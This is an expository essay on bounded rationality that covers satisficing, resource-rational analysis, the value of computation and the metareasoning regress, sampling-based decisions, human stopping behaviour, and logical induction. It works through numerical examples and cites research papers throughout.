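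The slack does make some general results possible. Suppose an agent doesn't know its deadline, and runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. For any deadline t of at least one second, the first program designed for t or longer has a time limit below 2t, and the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, the agent will therefore always have an answer at least as good as that of an agent who knew the deadline. This requires a signal when time runs out, such as the arrival of the next letter for the mail sorter.

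### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. An agent is resource-rational if it uses the mental procedure with the best balance of results and thinking costs, among those it can carry out. For a single judgment or decision, their formula for the best heuristic is, in simplified notation,

h* = argmax { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of the resources h uses] }, over all h in H

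H is the set of heuristics the person's brain can execute. Both expectations depend on her environment, what she has observed and what she already believes. The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning what her time, attention and memory would have been worth in later decisions.

In the A, B and C example, this formula again selects B. Lieder and Griffiths start from a definition of the best mind over a whole lifetime, then assume that life divides into separate episodes so that they can assess one heuristic at a time. The cost term accounts for the rest of the person's life. This simplification leaves out the resources that someone with a different ideal heuristic for every situation would need to store them all and select among them. They therefore also define a version that selects the best heuristic given limited information about the environment.

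Satisficing can be resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal in certain problems where information is costly. They and others also use the formula to explain many human biases, discussed in a later section.

Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a "methodological device" for building models of the mind, not as a new norm for judging people. Icard defends a similar formula, performance minus cost, as a way to assess agents as well as explain them.

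For either purpose, the values assigned to resources need independent support. Running A looks resource-rational if we value a second of the person's time at 1, and running C does if we value it at 40. A theorist who could choose this value after seeing the behaviour could justify any of the three programs. Icard notes that researchers often estimate the exchange rate between resources and results from data, but then have to use the same rate for every program. This constraint helps, though using a rate measured in a different task would be a stronger test.

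### Is limited rationality a kind of optimisation?

Simon rejected the view that limited rationality is just optimisation with more constraints, even though he had derived an optimal acceptance price himself. In 1955 he objected that an agent generally doesn't know what further search would require, or how to weigh its different goals against each other. In 1976 he granted that one can always account for the computation required and calculate the best point to stop. But he thought this obscured a shift from describing the best solution to devising workable methods for finding reasonable ones.

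One of Simon's examples was a method he and his colleagues developed for setting a factory's production levels. They assumed that the factory's costs followed a quadratic formula, because this made the best plan easy to compute. They thought the best plan for this simplified factory would be a good plan for the real one, even though they did not think the formula was exactly right. Simon regarded this as satisficing, although it involved exact optimisation within the model.

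The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-authors add an empirical objection, which Icard summarises. People often rely on simple heuristics that are probably not optimal, and they can do worse when they attempt a supposedly optimal method. (A later section covers when simple rules win.) An agent that tries to optimise its thinking also risks a regress, because it must think about how to do so, as the next section explains.

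Defenders of constrained optimisation reply that evolution, learning or a designer can do the optimising beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to. Suppose a designer spends 1,000 finding out that B is better than C. If choosing B over C gains 20 on each problem, the gains equal what the designer spent after 50 problems, and the agent never has to think about the choice. Lieder and Griffiths likewise believe that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already produced good mechanisms for most of our decisions.

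This is a good answer to the regress, but it leaves a problem for the claim that people use optimal procedures. The mail sorter's designers knew the speed and accuracy of every network. No such information guides evolution, and Icard cites work by Rich and colleagues arguing that where finding the best procedure is intractable, evolution can't be expected to find it either. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has its own limits, and they don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

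The standard can still be useful without that claim. We can tell that B is better than C without knowing the best possible program, just as we can compare two chess players without knowing perfect play. Simon also allowed that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. His objection is much stronger against treating the optimum as advice or as a prediction of what people do than against using net value to compare procedures.

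### Which limits excuse an agent?

All these standards depend on what we treat as fixed. Simon pointed out in 1955 that choosing a model's constraints means assuming what the agent controls. If someone keeps running C when B would net 20 more, whether she is irrational depends on why she does it.

If her memory is too small to hold B, C is the best she can do. Russell and Subramanian hold the hardware fixed in this way and treat the whole program as open to improvement. Lieder and Griffiths hold fixed the limits set by anatomy, physiology and metabolism, but note that some of these change with development or exhaustion. A large enough change can require a new analysis.

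She may instead have the brain for B but never have learned it. Simon described the mind as programmable, with skills that depend on teaching and experience. He observed that Bobby Fischer in 1972 played chess differently from Paul Morphy in 1861, largely because of the knowledge players had accumulated in between. It would be harsh to call Morphy irrational for missing ideas no one had yet discovered.

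An agent has a weaker excuse for not using a skill if she could have learned it. Suppose that learning B takes 200 units of resources, which she recovers after using B on ten problems. Someone who expects to face three problems should stick with C, while someone who expects a thousand should learn B. If the second person never learns B, running C may be the best she can do on each problem, but her failure to learn B is still a mistake.

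Habit is a harder case. Suppose she knows B but runs C automatically. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, the habit is part of her program and doesn't excuse her, because her hardware could run a better program. Lieder and Griffiths subtract the effort of overriding automatic responses from the value of a decision. If overriding the habit subtracts 5, B still nets 75 and she should make the effort. If it subtracts 25, B nets 55 and she should run C for now, although training herself out of the habit may be worthwhile.

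We could also subtract something for laziness. If a second of thinking is so unpleasant for her that it is as bad as losing another 30, B nets only 50, and C serves her goals better. But if we do this for every reluctance to think, no one will ever count as thinking too little. We would want separate evidence of the dislike, such as what she would pay to avoid the effort in other tasks.

It also matters whose utilities we use. Icard's version of the standard lets an outside observer set them instead of the agent. A doctor who skips a tedious calculation may serve her own goals quite well, but sparing her the boredom doesn't benefit the patient, for whom B is still worth 80 and C only 60.

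## How should an agent decide when to stop thinking?

The programs in the last section had fixed running times, and we knew what each answer would be worth. But an agent can usually stop thinking at many points, and it doesn't know in advance what further thought would show. To decide whether to go on, it has to estimate how much its choice might improve.

### The value of computation

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of thinking as an act with an expected utility of its own. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises their theory. In simplified notation, the value of a computation c is

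VOC(c) = E[value of the best act after c] − value of the best act now − cost of c

The agent estimates all three terms from its current beliefs. At each step it performs the computation with the highest value, until none has a positive value, and then takes the act that looks best. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B has an expected worth of 9, so an agent who acts now takes A. Thinking would reveal that B is worth either 14 or 4, with equal probability. In the first case the agent switches to B and gets 14, and in the second it keeps A and gets 10. The average is 12, which is 2 more than the agent gets by acting now. If thinking uses resources worth 0.5, the value of the computation is 1.5.

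Now suppose thinking would show B to be worth either 9.5 or 8.5. The agent would take A in both cases, so thinking is worth nothing, and its net value is negative if it uses any time or other valuable resources. It would still make the agent's estimate of B more accurate, but that wouldn't help with this decision. In general, if B will turn out to be worth 9 + d or 9 − d, thinking is worth (d − 1)/2 when d is above 1, and nothing otherwise, before subtracting the value of the resources it uses.

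A choice can feel hard but not be worth much thought. If option A is worth 10 and option B is equally likely to be worth 10.1 or 9.7, the options are almost equal, so finding out which is better gains only 0.05 on average.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Stopping early is only useful if the agent has an answer when it stops. An anytime algorithm always has one ready, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. A route planner, for example, might start with any route that reaches the destination and keep looking for shorter ones. The mail sorter in the last section worked similarly, running a fast network first and slower ones afterwards.

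Suppose a perfect answer is worth 100, and each second of computation halves the gap between the current answer's value and 100. The answer is worth 50 after one second, 75 after two, 87.5 after three and 93.75 after four. If each second of delay subtracts 10 from that value, the third second is worthwhile because it adds 12.5, but a fourth would add only 6.25. The agent should stop after three seconds, with a net value of 57.5.

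Some anytime algorithms also calculate an upper bound on the benefit of further thinking. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues) uses a planner that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the expected cost of reaching a goal. If the current plan has an expected cost of at most 105 and no plan can have an expected cost below 100, further planning can save at most 5. An agent for whom another second of planning costs 6 can stop without knowing anything else about the problem.

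### Looking one step ahead

The formula above values each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. This single-step assumption makes the value much easier to estimate, but it can make an agent stop too early.

Suppose A is still worth 10, and B is worth 9 plus two independent amounts, each equally likely to be +0.8 or −0.8. The agent can check either amount separately. One check would raise its estimate of B to 9.8 or lower it to 8.2. The agent would still choose A either way, so a single check appears to be worth nothing. But a quarter of the time both amounts are positive and B is worth 10.6, which is 0.6 more than A, so the two checks together are worth 0.15.

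If each check costs 0.05, an agent who looks only one step ahead sees a cost and no benefit, so it takes A. A better plan is to make the first check and stop if the result is bad, because B can then be worth at most 9. If the result is good, the second check is worth 0.3 before costs. An agent following this plan makes 1.5 checks on average and gains 0.15 − 0.075 = 0.075 after costs. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues therefore define the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations performed.

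They also describe a more realistic case, in which an emergency manager must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. She can run weather simulations that each predict either serious damage or none. Evacuating costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that is hit costs 20. She starts with a 10% credence in a serious hit, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and she would evacuate. In their model, one reassuring simulation lowers her credence to 5%. Staying then has an expected cost of exactly 1, the same as evacuating, so she has no reason to change her mind. A second reassuring simulation lowers the expected cost of staying to about 0.67. The chance of two such results in a row is 85.5%, so two simulations are worth about 0.285 before subtracting the cost of running them, while one alone is worth nothing.

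Looking one step ahead is optimal when each computation helps less than the one before, as with the halving errors above. It can also work well when that condition fails. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

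Lin and colleagues tested the assumption in settings where the world can change while an agent thinks, as when a Mars rover plans its route with a sandstorm approaching. Their simulated agent had to cross a windy 100-by-100 grid, and at every step it either planned a little more or moved according to its current plan. In one version, its initial plan had an average cost of 1,089, compared with 104 for the best possible plan. An agent that looked one step ahead did better in that version than every simpler rule they tried, including rules with a fixed amount of planning tuned to the task.

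It did less well in a version where the wind usually carried the agent away from the goal while it was thinking. The agent would sometimes drift into an unfamiliar cell, stop to think there and drift further. Planning for one to three steps at the start and then just moving was close to optimal. Lin and colleagues also tried predicting several steps of thinking ahead, but prediction errors accumulated and the method performed poorly. Repeating a crude estimate at every step may therefore be better than looking further ahead with a bad model of one's own thinking.

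### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the problem with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount immediately or deliberate first. There are several ways to deliberate, so she could also think about which to use, then about how to make that choice, and so on without end. If she must settle each new question before she can rationally answer the previous one, she will never save anything.

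One might hope that the higher questions are easy. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for when to plan and when to act is at most polynomially harder than running the agent's own planning algorithm to the end. They also prove that the problem is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest of the tractable problems. (Tractability here is relative to a complete list of the world's possible states, and that list can be astronomically long.)

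Despite these results, Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between the two, which continues the regress. With their method, setting up the problem of how long to run the planning algorithm may require running it to completion. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planning would unfold, and an agent that knew this would have little need to plan.

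The most practical answer is to settle on a stopping rule beforehand. Suppose that thinking about a problem always uses up 0.5 units of utility, and that its results add 2 units on half of an agent's problems and nothing on the rest. Thinking every time gains the agent an average of 0.5 per problem, compared with 0.75 if it could think only when doing so helps. An agent that always thinks therefore loses at most 0.25 per problem, on average, by ignoring every higher level of the regress. Choosing the rule requires knowing these averages, which a designer can measure once or the agent can learn from experience.

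Bounded optimality takes this further by optimising the whole program. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution, and bounded optimality has one for any finite machine. An agent running the best program doesn't need to justify each step of its thinking with another step, although its designer still has to find that program.

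The economist Barton Lipman took a more abstract approach in 1991. As Thorstad describes it, we add levels of deliberation to the agent's problem, infinitely many if necessary, until another level would add no new options. The regress ends at this fixed point, and the best option there determines what to do at every lower level. If that option is to satisfice, for example, the agent should satisfice without deliberating further. The approach shows that the question can have a consistent answer. But no limited agent could work through an infinite hierarchy to find it, and Thorstad objects that such a model is far from the situation real agents face.

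The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and choose by satisficing. Thorstad replies that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and a search order, and could deliberate about those too.

Thorstad judges each level separately. An act is rational if no other available act has a higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way does better once we include the time and effort it takes. People face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate at the higher ones, and the right answer to a high-level question may be to do nothing about it. Judging the levels separately removes the need to solve them all together. It also means that someone can rationally choose to rely on a quick method and still act irrationally when the method fails. This seems right to me only as a way of assigning labels unless we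 also say which level we care about, since a saver wants to know how to deliberate, while her creditors care what she did.

### Learning when to think

Callaway and colleagues developed a method that learns a stopping rule through practice. Before costs, a computation followed by the best further thinking is worth at least as much as that computation alone and at most as much as perfect information. In the example with two amounts of 0.8, these limits are 0 and 0.15. The method estimates the computation's true value as a weighted average of such limits, minus a multiple of the cost. It tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most.

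With equal weights on the two limits and a penalty of 0.05 for checking, the estimated value of the first check is 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.025, so the agent makes it. If the result is bad, perfect information has no value and the agent stops. If the result is good, both limits are 0.3 and the agent makes the second check. These simple weights give the best plan for this problem.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the first, an agent gathered evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. The learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the optimum, whatever the penalty for thinking, and on average scored about 20% better than looking one step ahead. In the second, the agent divided its thinking among two to five options. The learned rule scored 0.654 on average, compared with 0.660 for the optimum, 0.60 for looking one step ahead and 0.20 for thinking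 as long as possible. In the third, the agent planned a sequence of moves, and the learned rule reached 98.4% of the optimum on small problems. Computing the optimum for larger problems would have taken more than six hours.

They also counted the time spent on metareasoning in the tornado problem, where a manager has 24 hours to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities. Choosing which simulation to run next took one to three milliseconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned rule led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. The comparison leaves out training time, which is reasonable if the manager will use the same rule many times.

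The method needs an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs, and calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent work has either used approximations, such as looking one step ahead, or been limited to small problems, and it develops methods for considerably larger ones.

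### Deciding from a few samples

An agent can often think by imagining how things might turn out. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic on a day like today and take whichever route is faster in that picture. If she pictures each possibility as often as she expects it to occur, given her evidence, she is drawing samples from her credences. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out how many samples such an agent should draw.

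Suppose the bridge is faster 70% of the time. A driver who knows the odds always takes it and is right 70% of the time. A driver who draws one sample takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3, so she is right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the majority favours the bridge 78.4% of the time, which makes her right about 61% of the time. The gains shrink quickly, while each sample takes just as long as the last. The table assumes a long series of decisions of this kind, in which each act takes ten seconds and each sample takes one:

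| Samples per decision | Correct | Right answers per 1,000 seconds | Right minus wrong answers per 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 63% | 42.3 | 18.0 |

If mistakes carry no penalty, one sample earns the most because the driver makes more decisions in the same time. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, five samples are better. Vul and colleagues averaged over all possible odds, including many lopsided cases where a single sample almost always identifies the most likely option. They found that even with this penalty, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. More flexible rules, such as stopping once one option leads by a set number of samples, needed about as many samples on average.

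This could explain probability matching. When one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, people often choose the first on about 70% of trials, although always choosing it would earn more. An agent who decides from one sample would also choose the first lever about 70% of the time. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples people seemed to use in 25 earlier experiments and compared this with how much they could gain by always choosing the better option. The correlation was 0.61, so people seemed to think more when more was at stake.

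The correlation is across experiments that also differed in other ways, and it doesn't show that anyone was sampling. People might instead switch between levers because they suspect a hidden pattern in the payouts. The theory also assumes that people can draw samples that match what their evidence supports. That may be the hard part in a complicated problem, since even approximate inference is intractable in general.

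### Do people stop at the right time?

Thinking is difficult to observe, so in 2022 some of the researchers behind the learned stopping rule designed a game in which mouse clicks stand in for it. Players made three moves with a spider on a web, trying to collect as many points as possible. Each position hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Players could click to reveal a position before they moved, but each click delayed them by three seconds.

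In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. On average they earned 0.92 points per round less than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. The best strategy stops mainly when one path is far enough ahead of the next best. This lead also influenced when people stopped, but only about a third as much.

A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses could be. People tended to follow a path to its end before looking at another when the large amounts were at the ends of the paths, but compared the first steps of different paths when they were at the beginning. A strategy of looking one step ahead generally predicted people's clicks poorly and earned less than the best strategy. In a third experiment, players could reveal positions in any order. When the large amounts were equally likely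 anywhere, players worked forwards from the start far more than the best strategy required, though this reduced their earnings only slightly.

People therefore seem able to adapt how they plan, at least when they get plenty of practice and immediate feedback. The game also kept every revealed number on the screen. People who plan in their heads have to remember such numbers, which might change both the best strategy and how close they come to it.

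Experiments on simpler choices show a more consistent error. Participants make many quick decisions between two alternatives, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, and the usual model assumes that they gather noisy evidence until one answer is far enough ahead. Requiring a larger lead makes them more accurate but slower. Suppose that each piece of evidence takes a second and has a 70% chance of favouring the right answer, and that there are 20 seconds between decisions:

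| Lead required | Correct | Average pieces of evidence | Right answers per 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 35.1 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 33.0 |

Holmes and Cohen (2014) derived the trade-off between speed and accuracy that earns the most reward per unit of time, and described experiments in which people sometimes came close to it. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues, in *Do humans produce the speed-accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, derived four predictions from the hypothesis that people maximise this rate. Across all participants, their two experiments supported only some of these predictions. People typically gathered too much evidence, and so earned less than they could have by answering sooner.

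Some of this caution may be sensible. In the table, requiring a lead of 3 instead of 2 loses about 3% of the reward, while requiring a lead of 1 loses about 7%, so someone unsure of the best threshold should err on the high side. How close people come to the best strategy also depends on the task. When other experimenters used a slower task in which the best strategy was itself quite cautious, the average participant came very close to it, and about as many people were too hasty as too cautious.

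Caution can't explain every case. In another set of experiments, people spent too long choosing between options of nearly equal value, where they had little to gain from more thought, and they earned more when the experimenters limited their time.

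## How can a limited reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical claims?

The agents in the last section decided whether to think by assigning probabilities to the conclusions they might reach. But the result of a calculation is often a mathematical fact, and a coherent agent must already be certain of every such fact, including the remote digit of π in Savage's bet.

Someone who hasn't computed the digit would more naturally have a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities. Her total Brier score for the ten claims is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90, whichever digit is right. The coherent credences, 1 in the right digit and 0 in the others, would score 0, but she doesn't know which digit is right. If she imitates the ideal agent's certainty by picking a digit at random and becoming certain of it, she scores 0 one time in ten and 2 the rest of the time. Her average score is then 1.8, so she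 is less accurate on average than if she had kept her credences at 0.1.

Mathematicians treat some results as evidence for claims they don't prove. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall that they were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because a coherent agent would already have assigned the conjecture a probability of 1 or 0.

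### Early repairs

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker kind of coherence, which requires an agent's credences to respect only the logical facts she has worked out. A possibility stays open for her until she has ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. An agent who hasn't computed the digit may therefore have a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities. Once she has computed it, her credence in the correct digit rises to 1 and the other nine drop to 0, much as looking at the sky ruled out half of the umbrella table.

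The betting argument arguably supports this weaker rule better than the original one. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from her, but so could one who had already seen tomorrow's weather, and losing to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality.

But Hacking's rule permits too much. If someone hasn't noticed that 7 is odd, she can have a credence of 0.9 that the digit is 7 and a credence of 0.9 that it is even. She can also favour 7 for no reason. The less she thinks, the fewer requirements she has to meet. The rule gives little guidance on which credences are sensible before the proof arrives, which is what we wanted to know.

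The philosopher Daniel Garber relaxed logical omniscience to solve a related puzzle, the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. An agent who is already certain of the oddity can't raise her credence in the theory by conditioning on it. But if she is allowed to be uncertain about what the theory implies, she can learn that it predicts the oddity. Suppose her credence in the theory is 0.2, and she thinks the theory would turn out to predict the oddity with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Deriving the prediction then raises her credence in the theory to 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67.

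I. J. Good, who also proposed Type II rationality, focused on how credences change during thought, and called such credences evolving or dynamic probabilities. A chess player studying a position might start with a credence of 0.5 that White can force a win, move to 0.7 when she sees an attack, and fall to 0.3 when she finds the defence, all without any change on the board. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Russell and Wefald's observation that such estimates can't obey the standard axioms, and notes that later theories of bounded rationality often still used ordinary probability for unfinished computations, as did the examples in the last section. If the usual laws don't apply while someone is still thinking, we need another way to distinguish good sequences of credences from bad ones.

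### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues developed a standard for a limited reasoner's credences by replacing the single Dutch Book with a market that never closes. Each day, the reasoner publishes its credences in mathematical sentences as prices between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

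The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to produce its instructions for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, we consider every assignment of truth values that is still consistent with the listed theorems under the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Let Tᵢ be the trade on day i, Dₙ the list on day n, and W(T) the value of a trade under assignment W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

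{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : for every day n and every W consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound represents what Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call the trader's "finite risk tolerance". The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

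Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on the list on day 10. On day 9 the trader could still lose the 4.5 it has spent. From day 10 onwards every share is certain to be worth 1. The trader is therefore ahead by 50 on day 100, and its profits grow without limit, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that no one will ever settle. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30 pays 5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two sets of shares must be worth 10, so the trader is ahead by at least 5 even without knowing which set it is.

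The criterion is much more lenient than the original Dutch Book argument. A trader with one remote digit of π written into its program could buy a share in that digit for 0.10 and gain 0.90, but this single, limited gain does not count as exploiting the market. For that, the trader would need an efficient method that keeps finding mispriced sentences. A reasoner can therefore be uncertain about the digits and still satisfy the criterion.

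### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm and prove that its prices pass. It isn't obvious that such an algorithm exists, since its prices must resist infinitely many traders.

The algorithm first lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. It runs each program until it finishes or reaches its time limit, and a program that hasn't produced valid instructions by then makes no trade. Every efficient trader appears on this list, and on day n the algorithm considers only the first n traders.

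It then caps each trader's losses. For each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it creates a version of the trader that shrinks its trades whenever they could lose more than the remaining budget, and stops trading when the budget runs out.

Next, the algorithm combines all the capped versions into one trading firm, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its capped versions could too. The firm owns a fixed share of that version's unlimited profits and can lose at most 2 on everything else, so it would exploit the market as well. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

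Finally, it looks for prices at which the firm can't gain. Suppose that only two traders trade on a sentence. After weighting, the first buys ½(0.8 − p) shares at price p and the second buys ¼(0.2 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 0.45 − 0.75p, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first trader buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.1, so the firm makes no net trade. Bad forecasters lose their influence over prices when their losses exhaust their budgets. If this happens to the second trader, the price will rise to 0.8.

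With many sentences, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem is applied to a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that already cost 1 and sells only sentences that already cost 0, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) on day n, which keeps its total gain below 1 for ever.

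The continuity condition also rules out a paradox. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that bought one share below 0.5 and sold one at 0.5 or above would trade at every price. If its trades have to change gradually as the price changes, it must pass from buying to selling through a price at which it does neither.

### What a logical inductor learns

The proofs of most of the theorems show that if prices lacked the property in question, some efficient trader could make unlimited profits. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, gaining 0.2 each time with only 0.4 at risk. Every price therefore converges. The final prices are coherent, with 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence the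 axioms leave open.

A logical inductor can become confident in theorems before they are proved, which is more useful than getting them right in the limit, since a reasoner could do that just by waiting for the proofs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. We can prove the claim for any particular input n by running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in the claim for input n, measured on day n, approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these claims below their true value and wait for the proofs. The theorem covers any sequence of provable sentences that an efficient program can generate, however long the proofs are.

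A logical inductor also learns relations between claims before it can settle them. If its credences in a program's three possible outputs, 0, 1 and 2, were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of 1.2 and later pay out only 1. The three credences therefore come to sum to about 1 while the output is still unknown.

An efficient trader can compute the nth digit of π by day n, so the prices have to reflect the answer. But on day n we can also ask about a digit so remote that no efficient trader could compute it by then. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) is far too large to write out. If no efficient method can predict these digits, and a tenth of them are 7s, then the credence that the digit is a 7 approaches 0.1. It stays near 0.1 until the reasoner has the resources to compute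 the digit. This supports the natural answer to Savage's puzzle, given an assumption about π that is plausible but unproved.

According to the calibration theorem, if the reasoner keeps assigning credences near 0.8 to a sequence of decidable sentences, and the share of these that are true settles down, it settles at about 0.8. This guarantee does not apply if the share keeps fluctuating. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the parity of one remote digit determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. The sensible credence in each sentence is 0.5. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block is false, the share falls to 10% or less. The reasoner will look badly calibrated most of the time, although it could have done no better.

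Another group of theorems covers the reasoner's beliefs about itself. Its credence today comes to match the credence it expects to have later. If it thinks that further thought is equally likely to leave it at 0.8 or 0.4, its present credence should be close to 0.6, because at 0.5 a trader could buy now and expect to sell at a profit. Thinking can still move credences a long way, but not in a direction the reasoner could have efficiently predicted. Good's evolving probabilities lacked this constraint.

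It also trusts its later credences. Its credence in a claim, given that it will later be more than 95% confident in that claim, is at least about 0.95. This holds even for sentences about its own prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8, that price approaches 0.8 as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 it will fall on.

### What the guarantees leave out

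All of these are guarantees about the long run. For any margin of error, there is some day after which the credences stay within it, but the theorems put no limit on how late that day is, so they give no guarantee to someone who needs a credence by a fixed date. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to 0 for the first trillion days still meets the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time.

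The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting observations that has still influenced practical methods. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources could achieve nor a useful estimate of how much computation a particular task would need. Those are probably the most important numbers for someone building or studying limited agents.

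Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, and logical induction doesn't account for it either. The algorithm assigns probabilities to more and more sentences without regard to which ones bear on a decision. The last section's methods do choose which computation to run, but they assume that the probabilities of its possible results are already given.

A logical inductor doesn't always become nearly certain of a general claim, however many instances it has seen. A logical inductor for arithmetic comes to doubt that any proof of a contradiction exists below whatever length a computable function sets. But its credence that arithmetic is consistent at all lengths never approaches 1, because the axioms leave this open. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can approximate beliefs that approach certainty in a general claim as its instances accumulate,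 avoid unwarranted certainty and satisfy even a weak form of coherence.

### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar test to decisions. An agent faces a series of choices and can draw on hypotheses that predict high rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions prove accurate.

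Suppose that in each round an agent can take either a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if some new, remote digit of π is odd. One hypothesis recommends betting every time and estimates an average reward of 0.5. Another also recommends betting every time but estimates 0.9. If the digits behave as though they were random, repeated tests will show that the first estimate is right and the second is wrong, so the agent should take the bet. A logically omniscient agent would bet only when the digit was odd, and would average 0.7. If some efficient hypothesis could predict the digits, it could correctly estimate an average of 0.7 for its own recommendations, and the limited agent would have to follow them.

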